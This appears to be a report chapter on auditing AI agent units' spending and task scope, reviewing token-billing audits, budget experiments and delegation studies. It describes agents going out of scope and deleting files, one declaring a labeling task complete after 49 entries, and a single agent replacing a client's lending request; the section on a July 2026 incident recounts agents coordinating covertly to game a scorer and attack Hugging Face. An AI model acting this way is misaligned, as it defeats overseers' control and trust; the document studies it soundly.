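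*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the incentive to overreport usage. The provider charges for every token it reports but pays only for those it generates, so an invented token is pure profit. The customer can't count the reasoning tokens because the provider hides them, partly to stop competitors from copying the model. In four OpenAI models of the time, there were between 25 and 46 hidden reasoning tokens for every visible answer token. This shows that providers have an opportunity to overcharge, but it isn't evidence that any has done so.

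They propose two ways to audit hidden tokens. The provider could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the reasoning, which would prevent it from changing the record later. But if the provider had the model write useless text beforehand, the fingerprint would cover that text too. Alternatively, an auditor could predict the number of hidden tokens from the question and answer and flag bills that look too high. When Sun and colleagues tried this with a simple neural network, its predictions came within 25% of the true count in fewer than 30% of cases.

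Visible text allows a more exact test, which Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed. A provider can overcharge even for text the customer sees, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. "Morocco" might be one token or three. The test runs as follows:

1. The auditor sends the provider a random prompt and receives the answer with its reported tokens.
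2. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly that answer. This involves running the model several times while blocking every token that would depart from the text, then weighting the results to correct for the blocking.
3. Subtracting the estimate from the reported count gives a difference, E, which averages zero if the provider is honest.
4. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λE after each answer. The number λ determines how much each answer counts.
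5. If the score ever exceeds 1/α, the auditor flags the provider. Here α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm, so at 5% the threshold is 20.

The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the next count will be too high. The bets are fair if the provider is honest, so the gambler's expected holdings stay at $1. Because the holdings also can't go negative, they have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. This limit covers the whole audit, so the auditor can check the score after every answer and stop at any time. It requires a λ small enough that no single answer could make the score negative.

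With λ at 0.07, the value used for one of the models, a provider that added three tokens to every answer would multiply the score by 1.21 each time. Without any noise, the score would pass 20 after 16 answers, or after 45 if the provider added only one token to each. In simulations, Artola Velasco and colleagues caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers and never flagged an honest one in 150 audits of each of three models.

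The test requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. An auditor can get these for models with public weights, but for others the provider or a regulator would have to grant access. The test also can't check hidden reasoning, which makes up most of the bill for the models that Sun and colleagues examined.

A sponsor could adapt the same arithmetic to her own unit. She would pick finished tasks at random, have fresh agents with the same model and harness redo them, and define E as the unit's reported cost minus the cost of the rerun. With λ at 0.005 per dollar, a unit that padded each task by $20 would pass the threshold after about 32 tasks, or somewhat more with noise. This assumes that no rerun costs over $200 more than the unit reported. The test would also flag a careless unit that wasted more than the fresh agents did.

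In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that a dishonest provider can defeat several published audits, including the sequential test. A more secure audit would need evidence that the provider can't produce alone.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for auditing token bills. Agents often reach a model through a broker, which chooses the provider and passes on the bill. A broker could charge twice for one call and leave out another, and every receipt on the invoice would still be genuine. In this system, the customer signs the spending limits, and the sender and recipient both sign each handoff of a call. An auditor then matches every call the provider accepted with exactly one receipt and recalculates the total. Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof ties each token count to the computation that produced it.

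A basic check of signed logs failed in all 100 simulated attacks, while the new system rejected all 1,600 fraudulent queries. A stricter log check did as well as the new system on that test. With signed receipts, the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request, which is negligible for an agent that works for hours.

Signed limits would also help a sponsor detect calls that her unit had no permission to make, but she couldn't use them to check whether the job needed the permitted calls. If the testing group has three agents redo work that one agent has already finished, each of their calls will still have a valid receipt.

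## Experiments that change the budget

A sponsor with a reliable meter knows what her unit used, but not what it would have done with more money or less. Each run's cost is determined during the run, along with its result. As *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* points out, a cheap failure in a table of past runs may be a task the agent could never have solved, or one it would have solved if a cap hadn't ended the run. Similarly, if the testing group's most expensive tests find the most bugs, the extra spending may have helped find them, or buggy features may take longer to test. To tell these explanations apart, the sponsor has to set the budget herself, without regard to how hard each task is.

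### Cuts, announcements and unspent money

The $3,200 invoice for 40 tasks, or $80 per task, could come from a slack-seeking unit whose true cost is $60 per task, or from a budget-maximizing, honest or careless unit that spends $80. If the sponsor watches only spending, raising the budget is a weak way to tell these units apart, because all but the honest one might spend more.

A budget cut is more informative. Suppose the sponsor pays $2,800 and still orders 40 tasks. The slack-seeking unit needs only $2,400, so it can finish them all, while the others run out of money after 35. But the sponsor has to insist on all 40. If she accepts whatever the smaller budget buys, the slack-seeking unit can offer her about 34 tasks, which she values at $2,800, and keep about $780 of its $800 slack. The slack-seeking unit could also fail a few tasks on purpose to make the cut look harmful.

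She could instead announce a budget of $2,800 but quietly pay any overrun. A careless unit would overspend from the start because it doesn't track its spending. A slack-seeking or budget-maximizing unit should stay within the budget until it learns that she covers overruns without penalty.

Finally, she could let the unit carry unspent money into its next quarter. A slack-seeking unit would then have a reason to stop padding its work, since savings it could keep openly would be worth more to it than the padding. A careless unit would go on as before. Agents that shut down when their task ends have no next quarter, so the harness would have to keep the account and show it to their successors.

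The table assumes that a task costs the reshaping unit $80 too.

| Unit | $2,800 for the same 40 tasks | $2,800 announced, overruns paid | Unspent money carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack-seeking | Finishes all 40 | Stays within $2,800 until it learns that overruns are free | Cost per task falls toward $60 |
| Budget-maximizing | Finishes 35 | Does 35 tasks at first, then expands | Spends everything on tasks |
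| Reshaping | Drops 5 routine tasks | Drops routine tasks at first | Saves on routine work to pay for design work |
| Honest | Drops the 5 tasks that matter least to the sponsor | Stops at $2,800 or asks for more | No change |
| Careless | Finishes about 35, in no useful order | Overspends from the start | No change |

No experiment described below includes the carry-over, but several cover parts of the other two columns.

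### A cap, an announcement and a placebo

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* varied the cap and the announcement of the cap separately. Its 5,835 runs include calibration and side experiments. The main test used 136 short, buggy Python functions. An agent submitted a repaired function, learned how many hidden tests it passed, and tried again. The researchers ran each task four times under each of five conditions, for 544 runs per condition. When they enforced a cap, it was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

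Any added sentence, regardless of content, might change how a language model behaves. One group of capped agents therefore received a neutral sentence of similar length as a placebo for the sentence stating the budget. The neutral sentence described the task as one item in a batch of automated evaluations.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
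| No cap, budget stated | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap without mentioning it lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0). It also cut the tokens used per solved task about twelvefold.

Agents told about the cap solved 4.4 points more than agents with no added sentence, but agents given a neutral placebo sentence solved 7.2 points more. Compared with the placebo, announcing the cap lowered success by 2.8 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7. With a tighter cap, the loss was 4.2 points. A countdown of the remaining tokens did no better than a neutral line in the same place. Without the placebo, the researchers would have wrongly concluded that the budget message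 helped. They tried only one placebo wording, however, and its mention of an evaluation may have had an effect of its own.

The uncapped agents that read about a budget are the most relevant to the three models. They were told they had 1,532 tokens and used six times that on average, only slightly less than agents told nothing about a budget. That small reduction probably came from fewer runs reaching the hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens in the "uncapped" conditions, rather than from agents generally using less. Of the 544 runs with no added sentence, 136 reached the ceiling. If each used close to 40,000 tokens, they account for nearly all the tokens in that condition. With the budget stated, 121 runs reached the ceiling, and that difference of 15 runs is enough to explain the whole fall in average use. The neutral sentence might have had the same effect, but the researchers didn't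 test it without a cap.

This looks like the careless unit, which overspends from the start. Nearly all the excess came from runs that failed, and the agents kept submitting repairs long after passing the stated limit. Lin and colleagues similarly found that agents kept rating doomed tasks as feasible.

There is little sign of slack-seeking. Under the cap, agents who knew their allowance used 609 tokens on average and agents with the placebo used 602, so knowing the allowance didn't lead them to use it up. But the setup left them little room to pad, because replies were limited to 512 tokens each and agents could only submit another repair.

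The main model was a compressed open model with 30 billion parameters, far weaker than the best current agents, and repairing one function is a much shorter job than a quarter's software testing. A second model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 11.1% of its runs without a cap and in none with one. On a separate set of 18 short programs, the main model's success rate rose from 63.0% with a cap of about one attempt to 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. The larger caps improved results there, so a sponsor who saw only that spending had risen with the cap would have been wrong to call the increase slack.

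### Larger allowances for the same question

In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents with a larger budget would spend more on questions they could already answer at low cost. They gave agents a price list and a budget in abstract units. A local search cost 18, reading a document 22, a web search 70 and a call to a "deep research" agent 260. They ran 72 questions that ordinary search results could answer, each with budgets of 90, 240 and 480.

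| Model | Average cost, budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 | Extra spending per extra 100 of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 | 34 |

The last column is calculated from the smallest and largest budgets. An agent that always used up its allowance would score 100, and one that needed only the cheap evidence would score zero. All three models fall in between. Sonnet and Gemini went over the smallest budget on average, which was possible because the benchmark marked an overspent answer as a failure but didn't stop the agent in time. Each model had only one run per question at each budget, so some of the difference may be variation between runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain an increase at every step for all three.

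The extra money didn't lead to better choices. Gemini bought deep research on 1.4% of the questions at the two smaller budgets and on 19.4% at the largest, although none of the questions needed it. Those purchases account for most of the increase in its spending between 240 and 480. A budget of 240 couldn't cover a research call, so the larger budget may have let Gemini act on a tendency it already had.

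GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake. On 115 other questions, the answer was available only through deep research, and the full route cost about 322. GPT-5.4 never bought the research with a budget of 202, but bought it once with 370 and three times with 644.

This experiment can't test the budget-maximizing model, which predicts more output, because an agent that must give one answer to one question has no output to expand. Gemini paid more for the same answer, which fits slack-seeking and carelessness equally well. GPT-5.4 is harder to describe as a slack-seeker because it left most of its money unspent even where spending would have helped. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confuse whether they have enough evidence with whether they can afford the next action, which would explain both mistakes without slack-seeking.

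Letting Gemini save unspent units for harder questions later would help show whether it is slack-seeking or careless. A slack-seeking agent should then stop buying research it doesn't need, while a careless one should keep buying it.

The same model behaved differently when it couldn't see its budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro difficult questions and a limit on web searches. It made 7.9 searches on average with a limit of 10, 13.8 with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. Once the limit no longer constrained the work, raising it made little difference. An honest unit should behave this way, but so should a careless one whose waste doesn't depend on the size of its budget. Some of these agents stopped because they were stuck, so their low use doesn't prove they were thrifty.

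Liu and colleagues then added a tracker that showed the used and remaining budget after each step. With it, the agent kept using larger budgets, and its accuracy kept rising, after the plain version had leveled off. But the tracker also included an instruction to "make the best use of the available resources," and an agent that follows it will spend more whenever it has more. Before inferring a motive from such spending, the sponsor should check the harness for instructions about unused budget.

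### One budget for many tasks

AI-run units usually have to divide one budget among many tasks. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to this. Its agents had to label datasets with millions of entries, such as product listings and documents that a person or a language model might have written. Each agent had ten hours and 5 million tokens, far too few to read every entry with a language model. It had to build something that used fewer resources, such as a small program or a small trained model, and run that on the whole dataset. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time.

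Ten models tried three tasks twice each. Of the 60 runs, 39 ended when the agent declared the task complete, and the harness stopped the other 21 when they ran out of tokens. Eight of those 21 had not delivered the required file. In one of those eight, GPT 5.6 Sol wrote that it would monitor the budget, then launched a script that labeled thousands of examples and soon used up the remaining tokens.

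That is strong evidence against budget-maximizing behavior in those eight runs, because a unit that wants a bigger budget next time needs to produce results with its current one. Slack-seeking units also have to deliver enough to stay open, so carelessness is a better explanation than either.

The researchers repeated the 21 stopped runs with the same stated budget but no cutoff. Some results improved a great deal. Claude Opus 5's average score on detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where guessing scores 0.5, so the original cutoff had evidently kept it from doing useful work. But across the whole experiment, 47 of the 60 results were still clearly worse than the same model's answers when it read entries one at a time, compared with 48 before.

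Leaving budget unspent did not guarantee good behavior either. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saw the first 49 lines of a file, ignored a warning that there were more, labeled only those 49 entries out of millions, and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Judged by budget figures alone, it would look like the most honest unit in the study. A sponsor who wants to reward units for returning unused budget should therefore check their work first.

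A flat limit such as 5 million tokens also puts more pressure on a model that naturally writes more. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, avoided this by setting each model's budget at 20% or 80% of what it used without a limit. They gave the models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget to cover each set. The models had also attempted each problem separately at various budgets, so the researchers could work out how each model should have divided its tokens among the six problems.

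The study compared six models in 72 combinations of model, problem type, budget and tool access. The best division of the budget beat the model's own in 71 combinations and tied in one. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the best division relies on success rates they couldn't know in advance. But with 80% budgets and no tools, even an equal split among the six problems did better than three of the six models. That comparison also favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the model's solo attempts succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

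With the 20% budgets, models that missed a problem they could have solved had most often spent the money on other problems. With the 80% budgets, they had more often stopped after making partial progress. The models earned credit only for correct answers and had nothing to gain from dividing the money badly, so carelessness is again the simplest explanation. A reshaping unit could produce a similar pattern by funding the problems it prefers. To rule that out, the sponsor would have to check whether the overfunded problems are consistently of one kind, even when she changes their order.

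The scaling is useful for the cut in the worked example, which leaves 80% of the usual $3,200 budget, or $2,560. The slack-seeking unit could still finish all 40 tasks with that, because its usual spending includes slack. The careless unit would finish 32.

### Agents trained to follow a stated budget

Training can also make an agent's resource use track its budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small models (4 billion and 9 billion parameters) on tasks in simulated phone apps. At every turn, the agent read its total and remaining budget, which limited either tokens, steps or calls to the apps.

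Before training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. Training that rewarded only solved tasks produced an agent that used more resources on harder tasks but about the same amount regardless of its stated budget. When Lamb and colleagues penalized overspending, the agents learned to respond to the budget. They generally used more tokens and steps when it was larger, most clearly on hard tasks, but their use of app calls depended mainly on task difficulty and changed little with the budget.

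The agents trained under three of the penalty rules also made more app calls per step when the budget was tight, about 1.9 with 10 steps compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. Agents trained only on success made about one call per step whatever their budget. Much of the improvement carried over to a different set of tasks without further training.

One simple rule gave full credit for a task solved within the budget and none for any attempt that went over. Under this rule, how much of the budget the agent uses doesn't affect its reward, as long as it stays within the limit. It learns to treat the budget as available, so it may use more when the sponsor raises the budget, even though it was never rewarded for using more. A harsher rule scored any overrun −1. Agents trained this way generally kept within their budgets most reliably, but they solved fewer tasks within them. On average they were 6.0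 percentage points behind the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 for the simple rule.

A rising bill from a unit with this kind of training is therefore poor evidence of slack-seeking. Spending on easy tasks is more informative, because the trained agents' extra spending was concentrated on hard tasks, and higher spending generally went with more solved tasks. A slack-seeking unit has no reason to limit its extra spending to hard tasks, and its success rate shouldn't rise with its spending. If the extra money goes to easy tasks and no more of them are solved, the sponsor can rule out this kind of compliance, but she still needs the cut or the carry-over to rule out carelessness.

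### Five agents and one server

In all these experiments, someone else chose the allowance. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, let agents request their own. Five agents, which produced images, text, video, code and speech, shared a server with a capacity of 20 teraflops, a measure of computing speed. In each round, each agent asked for between 2 and 8. If the requests came to 20 or less, everyone received what they had asked for. Otherwise the server reduced every request by the same rule:

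received = requested × (20 / total requested)²

The square makes excessive requests wasteful. If all five agents ask for 4, each gets 4. If all ask for 8, the requests total 40 and each agent gets only 2.

Yet each agent does better in a single round by asking for more. Suppose the other four ask for 4 each. An agent that also asks for 4 gets 4. If it asks for 8, the total requested rises to 24 and it gets about 5.6, while the others drop to about 2.8 each. Asking for more helps an agent whatever the others request, so five agents that each pursue their own share in a single round will all ask for 8 and get half of what they could have had.

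The researchers ran the five-round game three times under each of three prompts. One prompt made the agent's own task quality its main goal and avoiding the reduction its secondary goal. Another reversed the order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. After each round, the agents received a report on the allocations and the reduction.

The agents asked for too much under all three prompts, and the losses were worst when the prompt put their own quality first. Putting the server first or leaving the goals unranked helped but didn't eliminate the problem. Huang and colleagues report that some agents consistently refused to lower their requests and counted on others to lower theirs.

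Of these results, this one is the closest to Niskanen's bureau, because the agents kept asking for more than the system could give. But more compute always raised an agent's quality score, and every prompt told it to pursue quality, so an agent that cared only about doing its assigned job well would make the same requests. The game also has no sponsor who decides what the output is worth, so it can't show whether the agents would produce too much of it.

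Excess demand can arise even when no agent wants a larger share. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly decided whether to claim a limited resource after seeing the last five to ten rounds. The agents tended to find patterns in what was mostly noise, such as assuming that a resource nobody had used lately would stay free. Because they reasoned alike, they made the same mistake at the same time and overloaded the resource. This should produce bursts of demand across many agents, so requests that stay high round after round, as some did on the shared server, need a different explanation.

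A small change to the server game would narrow down the motive. The researchers could set a level, say 3 teraflops, above which extra compute doesn't improve an agent's work, and tell the agents about it. An agent that wants only to do its job well should then ask for 3. If it still asks for 8, the researchers should look at what it does with the other 5. A budget-maximizing agent would use them to produce more output and cite that output in its next request, while a slack-seeking agent would deliver the same work and use the surplus for something else. A careless agent might have missed the limit, which the researchers could check by raising the limit to 5 teraflops and seeing whether the request changes.

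## Records of task scope and delegation

In nearly all of those experiments, the researchers chose the tasks, so the agents had little chance to change their remit. To detect a reshaping unit, a sponsor needs a list of what she assigned and a record of what the unit worked on.

### Four measures and an invented log

Four measures cover most of what she would want to know:

- the share of the unit's own compute that goes to assigned tasks
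- the share of assigned tasks that the unit passes on or drops
- the share of its finished tasks that it set itself
- the number of edits to its own instructions that change the remit, if the harness allows such edits

Suppose the software unit in the worked example now gets 100 tasks a quarter, 60 routine and 40 design, and each still costs $60. Between two quarters, the sponsor moves the unit to a newer model.

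| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Own compute spent on assigned tasks | $5,700 of $6,000 (95%) | $3,600 of $6,000 (60%) |
| Assigned tasks passed on | 4 | 30 |
| Assigned tasks dropped | 1 | 10 |
| Routine tasks passed on or dropped | 3 of 60 (5%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| Design tasks passed on or dropped | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Self-set tasks among those finished | 5 of 100 (5%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
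| Edits that changed the remit | 0 | 2 |

The unit's own bill is $6,000 in both quarters, so a sponsor who watched only spending would miss the change. A count of self-set tasks also understates it, because the 20 new ones cost $120 each and used 40% of the compute. The rows for each kind of task are the most informative. The unit used to shed 5% of each kind, but now sheds most of its routine work and hardly any design work.

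Edits to the instructions can distort the other measures. If one of the two edits removed the 10 dropped tasks from the remit, the log would list 90 assigned tasks and none dropped, and the share passed on or dropped would fall from 40% to 33%. The sponsor should therefore keep a copy of the original remit and measure against it.

The sponsor can't treat every edit as suspicious, though. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) considers agents with a written boundary on which parts of a project they may change. An agent may discover halfway through a job that it needs to change a file outside the boundary. The sponsor could forbid this, make the agent ask for an extension, or let it revise the boundary and record its reasons. If she allows extensions or revisions, she can check them for a pattern. A reshaping unit should keep removing routine work and adding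 design work, while an honest unit's edits should follow from what the tasks turned out to need. No published study appears to have counted such edits.

### When passing work on is cheaper

Efficient units also delegate, so the test for remit-reshaping is whether a unit delegates work it dislikes even when doing that work itself would be cheaper. Applying this test requires comparing the costs of both options and separately measuring the unit's preferences.

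*Partial Routing* (2026) describes a way to get the costs. A lead model and a cheaper worker model each do the same tasks alone. Another model labels the recurring subtasks in their work, and a judge scores both models on each one. The saving from delegating a subtask is

saving = 1 − (worker's cost / lead's cost)

so a routine task that costs the unit $60 and another unit $45 would save 25%. The method weighs this saving against the loss of quality, counting the average loss and the worst loss equally. Subtasks with a clear net benefit go to the worker, those with a clear net cost stay with the lead, and the lead decides about the rest during the job.

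Suppose a comparison like this shows that 20 of the routine tasks and 10 of the design tasks are better done elsewhere. An efficient unit would hand over those 30. The unit in the log also handed over 30, but 28 were routine and only 2 were design. It must have handed over at least 8 routine tasks it should have kept, and kept at least 8 design tasks it should have handed over.

*MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that direct subagents, measures unnecessary delegation and missed opportunities to delegate as separate rates. A sponsor could calculate both rates for each kind of task. A remit-reshaping unit would tend to delegate work it dislikes unnecessarily and miss opportunities to delegate work it likes. A unit that is simply bad at delegating would tend to make both mistakes whether or not it likes the work.

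She should also read the harness's instructions. The instructions in *DecisionBench* (2026) tell agents not to delegate when the gain in quality is worth less than the cost, and not to pass on work that the user explicitly asked them to do. If a unit sheds assigned tasks despite such a rule, that is fairly good evidence of a preference. If its instructions tell the lead agent to delegate anything routine, the delegation in the log is just the agent following instructions.

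### Which tasks models prefer

The evidence of what a unit prefers has to come from outside its log.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 language models pairs of tasks and had them start on whichever they chose. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as alphabetizing 20 words or 40. Three jobs were tedious (sorting, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Because a model might avoid long answers whatever the subject, the researchers compared tedious and creative jobs at the same output length. The models usually chose the short version more often when the job was tedious. This gap tended to be wider in more capable models, most clearly among those that always reason before answering.

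In another experiment, each model made 720 choices between professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Scientific and technical work ranked highest, and real estate, retail and finance ranked low. But the models' rankings of the sectors typically correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs hardly agreed at all. A sponsor therefore has to test the model her own unit runs on.

The researchers also gave the models free time with a few tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualizations, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Sessions like these could help a sponsor predict what a remit-reshaping unit would do when it sets its own work.

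These choices are very different from shedding an assigned task, because a model that picks metaphors over Roman numerals in an experiment hasn't been asked for Roman numerals. Several models also strongly tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position. The researchers corrected for this, but a sponsor with fewer trials might mistake it for a preference.

*Social Priors* (2026) uses a better design for this purpose, with 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks. It presents every pair in both orders and lets the model opt out. It also varies who benefits, so the same task may help a user or produce something no one will read. This matters because a model might avoid sorting words when no one will use the list but do it readily for a sponsor who needs it.

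Even a firm preference may not affect how an agent works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models wrote essays or translated text, and success would bring about an outcome that the model had ranked high or low, such as saving giant pandas. Wang and colleagues report that the study found no reliable effect on performance. Those preferences concerned the reward, not the work, so a dislike of tedious work could still affect performance. A unit that isn't allowed to shed such work might do it badly instead. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured task choice and task execution separately, with a judge scoring the quality of the work and the apparent effort. A sponsor could score the routine tasks that her unit keeps in the same way.

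An investigator could test the unit in the log by having fresh agents with the same model choose between routine and design tasks of equal cost. If they consistently choose design, the pattern in the log looks like remit-reshaping. If they are indifferent, something else caused it.

### Work that nobody requested

Coding agents provide the most evidence on self-set work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The agent had gone beyond the stated scope in 10.2% of these episodes, or about eight per 100 sessions. This is probably an undercount because it leaves out extra work that developers accepted or quietly removed. Developers objected more often to agents violating explicit constraints (38.3% of episodes) and misreading requests (27.0%).

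Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. On average, about 11% of the agents' blocks of code were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'. A stricter check reversed that comparison, so it's safer to call the two rates similar.

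Many sponsors would welcome the extra tests. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the finished code, the agents' added tests caught 68% of them, including some that the benchmark's own tests missed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that mostly involve building features, a larger share of the extra edits (58%) was code. A unit with a high share of self-set work may therefore be careful, useful or wasteful. The high share suggests reshaping only if assigned work goes undone or moves elsewhere. Goel and colleagues studied only runs in which the agent had completed its task.

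Some agents make changes when the user has asked for none. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. GPT-5.6 Terra edited files in 6 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. In one session, Kimi K3 changed three files after the user asked why the agent had handled a failure in a certain way. A few of the edits touched only comments or notes.

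It's more likely that these agents took the question as a hint than that they preferred editing to explaining. Kimi K3's reasoning in one session included the observation that the message was a question but "might be inviting a solution". Models in Wang and colleagues' experiments also liked explaining concepts, although those were earlier models and most of the questions weren't about code.

Stating an agent's remit more clearly can prevent many out-of-scope actions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary jobs, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which they went out of scope, for example by deleting a file that the user wanted to keep. Claude Code never went out of scope when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch. When the researchers removed that statement from the same scenarios, it went out of scope in 17.1% of them. The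 rate also depended on the harness, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 going out of scope in 1.1% of runs in one harness and 27.7% in another.

Before blaming the unit's preferences, the sponsor should state the remit precisely and keep the harness fixed. If the unit then resumes the 38 routine tasks, it had probably misunderstood its job. A remit-reshaping unit would already know the remit and would look for another way to shed the tasks.

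How a team divides its work can also widen a task's scope, even if no agent prefers the extra work. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a coding task that one agent solved with a 24-line change. When the researchers added a reviewer and a critic, the reviewer asked about a situation the user hadn't mentioned, the critic let the question stand, and the main agent wrote code for it. The new version had 32 lines and failed the tests. In a large unit with many reviewers, such questions could produce a lot of self-set work.

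### The OpenAI message board, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and many ended up working on something else. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

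OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In the first hours, the agents mostly helped one another look for valid solutions to their own tasks. By July 10, most messages were about collective projects to make the benchmark's scorer accept invalid solutions. By the afternoon of July 11, roughly 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack. One agent became a coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents often passed parts of its assignments on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

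Each of these agents had its own task and budget, and no sponsor had given them a common remit, so they were not an AI-run unit. They did build much of the structure of one, including project owners and a veto system. By the measures above, they seem to have reshaped their work drastically. They put assigned tasks aside, took on new ones from each other and often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. But the 60% figure is a share of messages and files, and the share of compute may have been quite different.

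The reasons the agents wrote down are the best evidence that they were pursuing a passing score. The investigators had AI agents label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
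| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% had the scorer as their main reason, and about 30% had solutions or other agents' records. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, produced these labels, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check them closely.

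Other facts support the same reading. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way, and the agents that looked for shortcuts usually had one of those tasks. The coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack when it found no connection to the programs in the agents' tasks. Another agent gave up an experiment minutes before submitting its work because the experiment might have made its own task fail.

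But a wish to pass their own tasks can't explain everything the agents did. Many of them shared tools that were no use for their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs and could only benefit others, and one of these volunteers still had a very large budget left.

This is weaker evidence of reshaping than it looks, because many of the volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of passing and so thought they were giving up little. Other agents also pressured them. According to a researcher whom the investigators cite, OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated a message from another agent as an instruction. An agent that did so changed its work because it accepted a new remit from someone else, and it may have had no preference about the work.

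The agents' attempts to get a passing score therefore explain most of the shift, and their willingness to help other agents explains much of the rest. The reshaping model adds little because it predicts a move toward a preferred kind of work, whereas these agents moved between quite different projects, depending on which seemed most likely to get a solution past the scorer.

One way to check this is to compare how often agents abandoned impossible and solvable tasks. Agents that wanted only to pass should have abandoned the impossible ones much more often, while agents that preferred the collective projects should have abandoned both at similar rates. The comparison would need transcripts from agents that never used the message board, because the investigators' set is missing most of the agents that stayed with their tasks. In a new experiment, researchers could tell some agents partway through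 that they had already passed. An agent that wanted only the score should then stop, while one that preferred the collective work should use its remaining budget on it.

### Teams compared with single agents

If a sponsor replaces one agent with a team, the team may interpret the same remit differently. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution was also harmful. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on the business goal but lower on ethics, which was scored using Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

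One consultancy task asked how a bank could make more profit from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory, and proposed financial health programs instead. The team kept to the request and designed loans for people in low-income areas, with automatic offers to refinance. In general, single agents refused or replaced the request more often than teams did. But refusals account for only about a fifth of the difference in ethics scores, and the rest remained among proposals that did what the client asked.

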